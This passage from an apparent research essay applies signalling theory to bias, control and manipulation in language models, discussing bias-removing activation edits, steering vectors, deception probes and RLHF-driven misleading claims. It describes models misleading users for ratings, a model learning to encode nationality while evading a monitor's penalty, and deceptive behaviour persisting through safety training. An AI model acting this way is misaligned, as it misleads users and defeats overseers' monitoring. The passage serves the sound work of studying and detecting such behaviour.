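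The two measures also distinguish bias from manipulation. The inspector and the buyer share the same measure, which gives a distortion of 0.375 for the current labels and 0.25 for honest ones. Both would benefit from a better instrument, but the seller would lose by becoming honest.

Martínez's point about fairness is less convincing for a buyer who visits the shop only once and takes home a bad product, since other people got the benefits of the code. The midpoint also treats a unit of distortion as equally important to both parties, which the payoffs alone cannot justify. Davis, in *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'*, agrees with Martínez that senders and receivers have different interests and share information strategically, but he says that a single signal can be deceptive. He argues that signals designed to reflect the facts that matter to a decision differ from signals designed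 to control other people's decisions, whether or not we call the second kind lying. His example is a health agency that advises the public against masks to save the supply for doctors. The agency may choose the best available outcome, but its advice is a poor guide to avoiding disease.

### Whether parts of one network can manipulate each other

When payoffs are identical, Martínez's two distortion measures become one. This suggests that the parts of a network trained on a single loss cannot manipulate each other. Let $u(s,a)$ be the payoff that both parts receive for act $a$ in state $s$, and let $a^*$ be what the receiver would do if it knew the state. For a misleading signal to benefit the sender at the receiver's expense, both of these would have to be true:

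$$u(s,a) > u(s,a^*) \quad\text{and}\quad u(s,a) < u(s,a^*).$$

They contradict each other, so on Skyrms's definition no part of such a network could manipulate another. The parts could still be biased, and an outsider could control them. Manipulation could arise only between the model and someone outside it, such as a reader or a rater.

However, the argument does not rule out misleading signals that training reinforces. In another of Fallis and Lewis's examples, changing one payoff gives the sender and receiver identical interests. There are three equally likely states, but only two signals are in use so far. The sender uses signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 3. In state 2 it uses signal 1 two times in seven and signal 2 otherwise. Signal 1 lowers the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 2/9, so it misleads when the sender uses it in state 2. But in that state the receiver's response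 to signal 1 gives both parties a payoff of 5, compared with 2 for the response to signal 2, so learning favours the misleading signal. On Fallis and Lewis's definition this is deception, although both parties gain. So a single loss rules out manipulation but not every kind of deception.

It also matters whether training uses a single loss. Lowe and colleagues' agents each had their own payoffs, so they could in principle have manipulated each other. Most chatbots are trained in successive stages with different objectives, so an early component may owe its present form to pretraining, which rewarded predicting text, while a later one has adapted to ratings.

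Suppose the early component learned to mark a product as good whenever the text praises it, because this helped to predict advertisements. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for recommending products that satisfy buyers. The early component still marks every good product as good, but it also marks the half of the bad products that are well advertised as good. The later component would do better with more accurate marks. Training favoured different things in the two components, so the claim that they share all their interests is false if payoffs include those that shaped each component.

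This is a counterexample to shared interests, but not yet a case of manipulation. Pretraining rewarded the early component for predicting advertisements, never for misleading the later one. After pretraining, nothing rewards it for the old task, and fine-tuning can adjust both components to reduce the new loss. The false marks are left over from pretraining, which makes them bias.

An early state would count as manipulating a later stage only if something rewarded it for its effect on that stage. *Sender-Receiver Systems within and between Organisms* (2022) treats memory as messages sent over time between stages of the same organism. A person who sets her watch five minutes fast, for example, misleads her later self to serve her present aim of being punctual. Pretraining does not reward early states for their later effects, because each update reduces only the current loss. But developers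 might fine-tune several pretrained models and keep the one whose behaviour changed least. If it changed least because an early state misled the components that fine-tuning was supposed to adjust, the developers' choice would reward that state for misleading those components.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, cites experiments in which researchers deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into models and found that it persisted through safety training. Persistence alone does not show that a trait misled the training, because the training may never have reached it.

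### Assigning payoffs to a model

The example specifies the seller's payoff, but a deployed model earns no commission. If a model labels products for a shop, its payoff might be the loss in pretraining, the ratings in fine-tuning, the shop's revenue or a goal stated in the prompt. The choice of payoff can change how we classify the same false label. If raters rewarded enthusiastic descriptions that they could not check, training reinforced the false labels because they misled the raters. If the model mislabels products only because the shop's prompt tells it to increase sales, the shop is controlling the model to manipulate the buyer.

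Shkolnikov warns against inferring a motive from an output. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades without admitting it, but the odds of that outcome do not depend on whether it misleads anyone. Even a consistent preference for a false answer may have a cause other than the advantage of misleading. Shkolnikov therefore compares denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, with admitting one that did not, which protects nothing. A model that favours only the first falsehood seems to be responding to the advantage of misleading.

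This comparison is not sufficient, because the inspector's instrument in the shop example also errs only in the direction that increases sales. It misses defects but never invents them. Shkolnikov's stronger criterion is that the preference must change with the advantage of misleading the recipient. If the seller earned his commission on refusals instead of sales, he would start calling good products "bad", but the instrument would still miss half of the defects.

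Even a preference that changed in this way could come from the model's prompt or training data. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person who reads out a misleading script that someone else wrote. On the signalling account, the script can still be manipulative, but the sender whose payoff explains it may be its author rather than the person reading it.

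## Tests for bias, control and manipulation inside language models

Researchers can test for bias by changing an applicant's apparent race or gender and leaving the rest of the application alone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with models deciding whether to interview job applicants. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In short prompts like those in earlier research, the instruction worked, and race changed the interview rates of four open models by about 2 percentage points at most. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding either a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or a rule that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, consistently favouring Black applicants over White ones and women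 over men.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal these gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

### Neutralising race and gender

Karvonen and Marks then tested whether the open models' decisions depended on internal information about race and gender. On a separate set of synthetic prompts, they averaged the activations at each layer for Black people and for White people and took the difference. After rescaling, this gave them a race direction of length 1, and they found a gender direction in the same way. They then edited every activation $v$ while the model read a résumé:

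$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d.$$

Here $d$ is race or gender, $u_d$ is its direction, $\langle v, u_d\rangle$ is the activation's position along that direction, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If White applicants averaged 2 along the race direction and Black applicants averaged 6, the edit would move every application to position 4. In early tests, setting the position to 0 instead severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

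The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all cases. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and in settings without bias the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Since the edit reduced the gaps and did little damage, the models were probably using the information along these directions.

A direction found from people's names might represent something about the names other than race, such as how common they are. To test this, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit derived from names greatly reduced this gap too. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but their most obvious connection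 with the names is that both are associated with race.

The edit does not explain why the models favoured these applicants. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the cause was language about diversity in one company's description of its culture, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted that language.

### Why a probe for gender is not a test for bias

The short prompts also indicated the applicant's gender, so a probe for gender would presumably have succeeded whether or not the model's decisions were biased. Suppose half the applicants are women, and a model selects 56% of the women and 44% of the men for interview. Despite this 12-point gap, the decision carries only 0.01 bits of information about gender, while a probe that identifies gender with 95% accuracy extracts 0.71 bits from the activations. If the model stopped using gender, the information in the decision would fall to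 zero, but the probe could still extract 0.71 bits. Both figures would stay the same if the model favoured men by 12 points instead.

A model may even need this information to be fair. If referees tend to understate women's achievements, a model can correct for this only if it can tell which letters are about women.

A model can carry information about race without a gap in its decisions, as in a study of mortgage applications. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of applications with identical finances. One application in each pair had a name associated with Black Americans, and the other had a name associated with White Americans. Gemma-3-12B approved both groups at similar rates and with similar confidence, yet the average difference between paired activations grew from 0 at the start of the network to a length of about 1,200 near the end.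 Some of that difference may reflect the general size of the activations, which Karvonen and Marks found to be exceptionally large in Gemma-3 models.

Tripathy and Buckmann then added multiples of this average difference to the activations to change the decisions. In some of Gemma's middle layers, pushing approved applications with White names towards the Black average could reverse nearly all the approvals. Pushing approved applications with Black names towards the White average reversed far fewer. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry was the opposite. Differences taken from Gemma's late layers also changed decisions when the researchers added them at a middle layer, so they were not just noise.

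Tripathy and Buckmann call this latent bias. But apart from zero, they tested only strengths of 5 to 40 times the average difference, while the names themselves produce that difference once. The decisions were fair when the difference was at its natural size. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider could control the decisions through this direction, but not that the model used names unfairly by itself. The opposite results for Gemma and Qwen also make it less likely that both models had absorbed the same stereotype from text. There is still a practical risk, because another language model could rewrite the prompt until the decisions became biased against Black applicants, and fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer had a similar effect.

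Removing a direction doesn't guarantee fair output either. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing the gender direction in recommendation models made their activations less sensitive to gender but made the recommendations for different users diverge more. Some methods therefore judge an edit by its results. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) compares how edits of several strengths affect fairness and accuracy, while *DSO* (2025) learns the edit that best controls fairness. Such an edit can succeed even if nobody knows what the edited state represents.

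*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) sets a stricter test for models that grade other models' answers. Adding a bias direction should reproduce the biased score on a neutral input, and subtracting it should restore the fair score on an input that triggered the bias. The paper also limits how much an edit may disturb the ranking of the answers, since scrambling all the scores could hide a bias without correcting it. Passing in both directions is better evidence of what the model uses than removal alone, but it doesn't explain why the model came to use it.

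### Steering a trait

To control a model by steering, researchers compare its activations on prompts that do and do not bring out some trait. They average the difference to get a vector $v$ and add a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

In 2025 Chen and colleagues (not the team that built the probes for user attributes) published such directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits including sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users.

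Successful steering shows how later layers respond to a vector, but not what the vector meant before anyone added it. Similarly, female frogs would probably have been attracted to a "chuck" played to them before any male made the sound, even though it was not yet a signal of anything. To show that a persona vector was already a signal, researchers would need to find that the model produces it under certain conditions without steering, that later layers respond to it at its usual strength, and that training kept it because of that response.

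Different vectors can also have the same effect. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers use only the first to set how formal the reply is. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) then makes the reply equally formal. If the second number indicates whether the user is a lawyer, a probe would give different readings for the two edited activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each number of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

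$$J(v+v_0) = Jv,$$

so, for small changes, nobody can tell $v$ from $v+v_0$ by the output. The argument requires the model to have directions that its output ignores, which Venkatesh and Kurapath think is usual in large models.

They tested this on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random vector at right angles to $v$ changed the measured trait by only 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also extracted vectors in two ways, from the average difference between contrasting prompts and from the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that quite different vectors steer equally well, or that neither had much effect at that strength.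 Excluding the second possibility requires comparing each vector with no steering.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the account. On the information-theoretic account, (1, 0) and (1, 5) change what the activation represents in different ways, because (1, 5) also alters the number about lawyers. On the signalling account, that number is not a signal if no later layer responds to it, so the difference between the vectors does not matter. But evidence of what the sender does must still come from the model's own states on the signalling account, and steering overrides those states.

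Other results count against treating a steering vector as the internal form of a single trait. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, with the change in carelessness 18% as large as the change in nervousness. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that directions for the five main personality traits worked well as probes for detecting those traits but less well for producing them through steering.

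*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a successor to the work on persona vectors, tries to connect these vectors with training. It compares the traits that two open models show by default with those that steering can bring out. When the models acted as clinicians, their defaults matched experts' views of what was desirable on 16 of 17 traits. The paper attributes the defaults to training, which is plausible because developers try to train desirable behaviour. This is evidence about why a model behaves as it does, but not yet about why any particular direction exists. The paper also used a related fine-tuned model to recover a direction that the usual method had failed to find. Failing to extract a direction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the trait.

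### Probes for strategic deception

Researchers need only prompts that bring out a trait to steer it, but to train a probe for manipulation they need examples that someone has correctly labelled as manipulative or honest. In 2025 several groups, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained probes to recognise deception from a model's activations.

Kumar (2026) reports in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that on clean tests such probes rank a random deceptive answer above a random honest one more than 96% of the time, but that they often fail when the test differs from the training data. In models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, training the probes on a variety of writing styles raised the figure to about 98% on styles they had not seen. The ordinary probes had therefore learned something about the style of their examples, and a probe trained on varied styles could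 still depend on some other feature the examples share.

*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's true and false answers about geography, such as the capitals of countries. The probe then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the paper acknowledges that it may have recognised the template used to produce the lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a method that keeps the last words before the probe's reading the same. After each answer, the researcher asks the model whether the answer was deceptive, fills in "No" as its reply, and probes the activation at the end. That activation can still carry information about the earlier text.

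Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the labels are the main obstacle to evaluating such a detector. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect's shape misleads predators, but the insect isn't trying to mislead them. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

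Researchers often induce deception by giving the model a role, which also makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving or only playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model guards secret documents and has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the breach, but it also described its posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues suspect that it treated the prompt as a fiction exercise, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

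Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they struggled to make it say otherwise. But when they asked it to stop role-playing after a MASK scenario, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a researcher who labels its claim to be Qwen as a lie trains the probe on a mislabelled sincere statement.

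Smith and colleagues considered detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, but this still requires knowing what it believes. Written reasoning can help when a model states a plan to deceive. But if researchers take all their deceptive examples from such cases, they can't tell whether a probe would detect deception that the model doesn't write about.

This objection applies less directly to manipulation as the signalling account defines it. A sender that misleads receivers because it benefits can be manipulative even if, like the firefly, it has no beliefs about them. Smith and colleagues discuss a relevant experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a copy of itself that made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that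 mentioned nationality explicitly. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically.

Smith and colleagues say it's unclear whether the model plans this or has merely acquired a habit. Either way, the reward and the penalty explain the critical wording. It usefully signals nationality to the copy that makes the decisions, which benefits from the same reward, but it misleads the monitor, and training preserved it partly because it avoided the penalty. Researchers who know how the model was trained could therefore label such summaries as manipulative. But a probe trained on those labels might work only for this model, since Smith and colleagues expect the mechanisms behind habits of deception to differ from case to case.

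### Claims before and after training on human feedback

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether rewarding a model for satisfying users makes it less truthful. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for whether it is true. In their simulated marketplace, a user wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, and can see only the prices. They told Llama-3-8B that the cheapest product had the feature in 1,200 scenarios, that it lacked the feature in another 1,200, and nothing about the feature in a further 1,200. They compared the model's replies before and after training on human feedback. The table gives the share of replies that claimed the product had the feature.

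| What the model was told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In these scenarios, before training, a reply claiming that the feature was there raised the probability that the model had been told so from 33% to 73%. After training, such a claim raised it to only 39%. Across all replies, including those that were uncertain or denied the feature, the information a reply carried about what the model had been told fell from 0.47 bits to 0.11 bits.

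The model might have become confused about the products, or it might have stopped reporting what it knew. To separate these possibilities, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability of its answer as its internal belief, $p$. They let $y$ be 1 if the model's reply to the user claimed the feature and 0 if it denied it. Their "Bullshit Index" is

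$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. If claims always match beliefs, the index is 0. It is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes, just as an inverted code carries as many bits as the original, so Liang and colleagues check the sign of $r$ to recognise systematic lying. An index of 1 means that the claims have no linear relation to the beliefs.

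Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than less able to track them. But the study took the "internal" belief from the model's output and did not look for the feature in the activations. A model's beliefs might also differ between answering a multiple-choice question and advising a customer, the kind of change between contexts that Smith and colleagues warn about.

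This index can distinguish some causes of false labels that mutual information cannot. In the mislabelled products example, the index is 0 for the inspector with the faulty instrument, because his labels match his beliefs, and 0.42 for the seller, who knows which products are bad. But it is also 0.42 if the inspector knows the truth and an outsider changes half of his "bad" labels, so the index cannot distinguish manipulation from control.

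Liang and colleagues also measured effects on both parties. After training, more than 80% of replies received the highest rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48% over the original model. For users, they estimated how much each of several misleading techniques reduced the payoff. Paltering (misleading someone with true statements) reduced it by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. Unsupported claims reduced it by about the same amount before and after (0.58 and 0.53). These estimates come from comparing replies with and without each technique, so other differences between the replies may explain part of the loss.

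The marketplace model therefore comes close to meeting the definition of manipulation. Its replies mislead users, leave them worse off and receive higher ratings, and the ratings explain why training reinforced the replies. The model need not intend anything, but the misleading replies must have received better ratings than accurate ones would have. The rise in satisfaction makes this likely but does not prove it for any particular reply.

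Later theoretical work examines this condition for sycophancy. In *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a model can agree with a user's mistaken belief or correct it. Agreement has the advantage if

$$Q(\text{approval} \mid \text{agree}) > Q(\text{approval} \mid \text{correct}),$$

where $Q$ is the probability that the feedback is favourable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise looks for the cause in the comparisons between replies that people make for training. To check whether this condition holds, one has to examine the feedback, because the finished model's activations do not record how people would have rated its other possible replies.

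### How much a persuading model reveals

A model can also influence people by choosing what to reveal and when. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, adapted Bayesian persuasion to conversations in which one language model tries to increase another's support for a claim. They define the information in the sender's message at step $t$ as

$$I(m_t;\omega_t \mid \mathcal H_{t-1}),$$

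where $m_t$ is the message, $\omega_t$ is the state of the world and $\mathcal H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. This is how many bits the message adds, on average, to what the receiver could already have learned. A low value could mean that the sender is holding something back.

In their experiments, they measured how similar the messages were in meaning as a substitute for this quantity, and found that larger models varied their messages more as a conversation went on. But variety is a poor measure of how much information messages carry about the world. A sender could use a different slogan each time without revealing anything, while two nearly identical sentences could fully reveal the state of the world if the sender used one for each state. The marketplace study avoids this problem because the researchers decided what to tell the model about each product, so the number of bits can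 be calculated from its replies.

Cheng and You measured influence more directly, on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. DeepSeek-R1 moved a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. It moved a Mistral model by 1.48 points with one message and by 1.81 over three rounds. Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Llama model to persuade, which raised its average effect over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. On average, the trained model also became more persuasive with both of the target models that were not used in its training, so it had not merely learned to exploit one model.

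These gains don't show that anyone was manipulated. The sender's payoff depended only on the receiver's final position, whether or not the claim was true, and a receiver can move a point or two along the scale for good reasons. To identify manipulation, one would also need to know whether the change in position left the receiver better or worse off.

Selective disclosure makes the information harder to measure even in theory. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, as in Bayesian persuasion, but can privately run more and report only the results it likes. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain from such selection, the sender can no longer achieve the payoff it would get under full commitment. Their model is about economics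 in general, but a language model that misleads with true statements poses a similar problem for its readers, because the value of a true statement depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

### Which distinctions needed facts from outside the model

Control is easier to establish from inside a model than bias or manipulation, because it depends on where a state came from. An ordinary network computes each activation from the input and the weights, so anyone who has both can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the activation the model used. A difference larger than rounding error would show that something had changed the activation. This test works without knowing what the change means, but it detects only edits to activations. To detect control through a prompt or fine-tuning, one has to look at the prompt or compare the weights with an earlier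 version.

Detecting bias also required comparing outputs. Karvonen and Marks first found gaps in interview rates by changing the applicants, then traced the gaps to directions in the activations. In the mortgage study, the decisions were fair, but the activations still differed by race and steering could change the decisions. Even the hiring gap is bias in the strict sense only if it isn't explained by someone gaining from it. If raters had rewarded models for favouring Black and female applicants, those ratings would help explain the gap, and the same edit would still have removed it.

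The decisive facts for manipulation were the rewards in training and the effects on receivers, but measurements inside the marketplace model could still help. If a probe could use the activations to distinguish products with the feature from those without it, and an intervention showed that the model used this distinction in other answers, ignorance would be a less likely explanation for the false claims. The model might still be following a shop's instructions, repeating a habit or responding to what raters had rewarded, and the users' losses would not appear in the activations.
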